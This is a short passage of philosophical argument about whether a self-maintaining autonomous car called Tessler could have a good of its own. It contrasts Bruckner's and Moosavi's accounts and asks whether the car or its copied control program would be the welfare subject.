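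Bruckner supposes that all humans die and leave thousands of Tesslers behind, to show that Tessler's good isn't just its usefulness to people. He thinks that driving off a cliff would still be bad for the cars. Moosavi's account implies that it wouldn't be, because an artefact's parts have functions only in relation to human purposes, so the brakes would have no function once everyone was dead. But a Tessler that kept charging and repairing itself for its own continued operation would look much more like her sheep than like a knife. We can't use her argument to choose between these comparisons without first judging whether the car benefits.

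It is also unclear whether the car or the program that controls it would be the welfare subject. If an engineer copied the program into a new car and scrapped the old one, the body that Tessler had maintained would be gone, but everything that had guided its maintenance would still be running.
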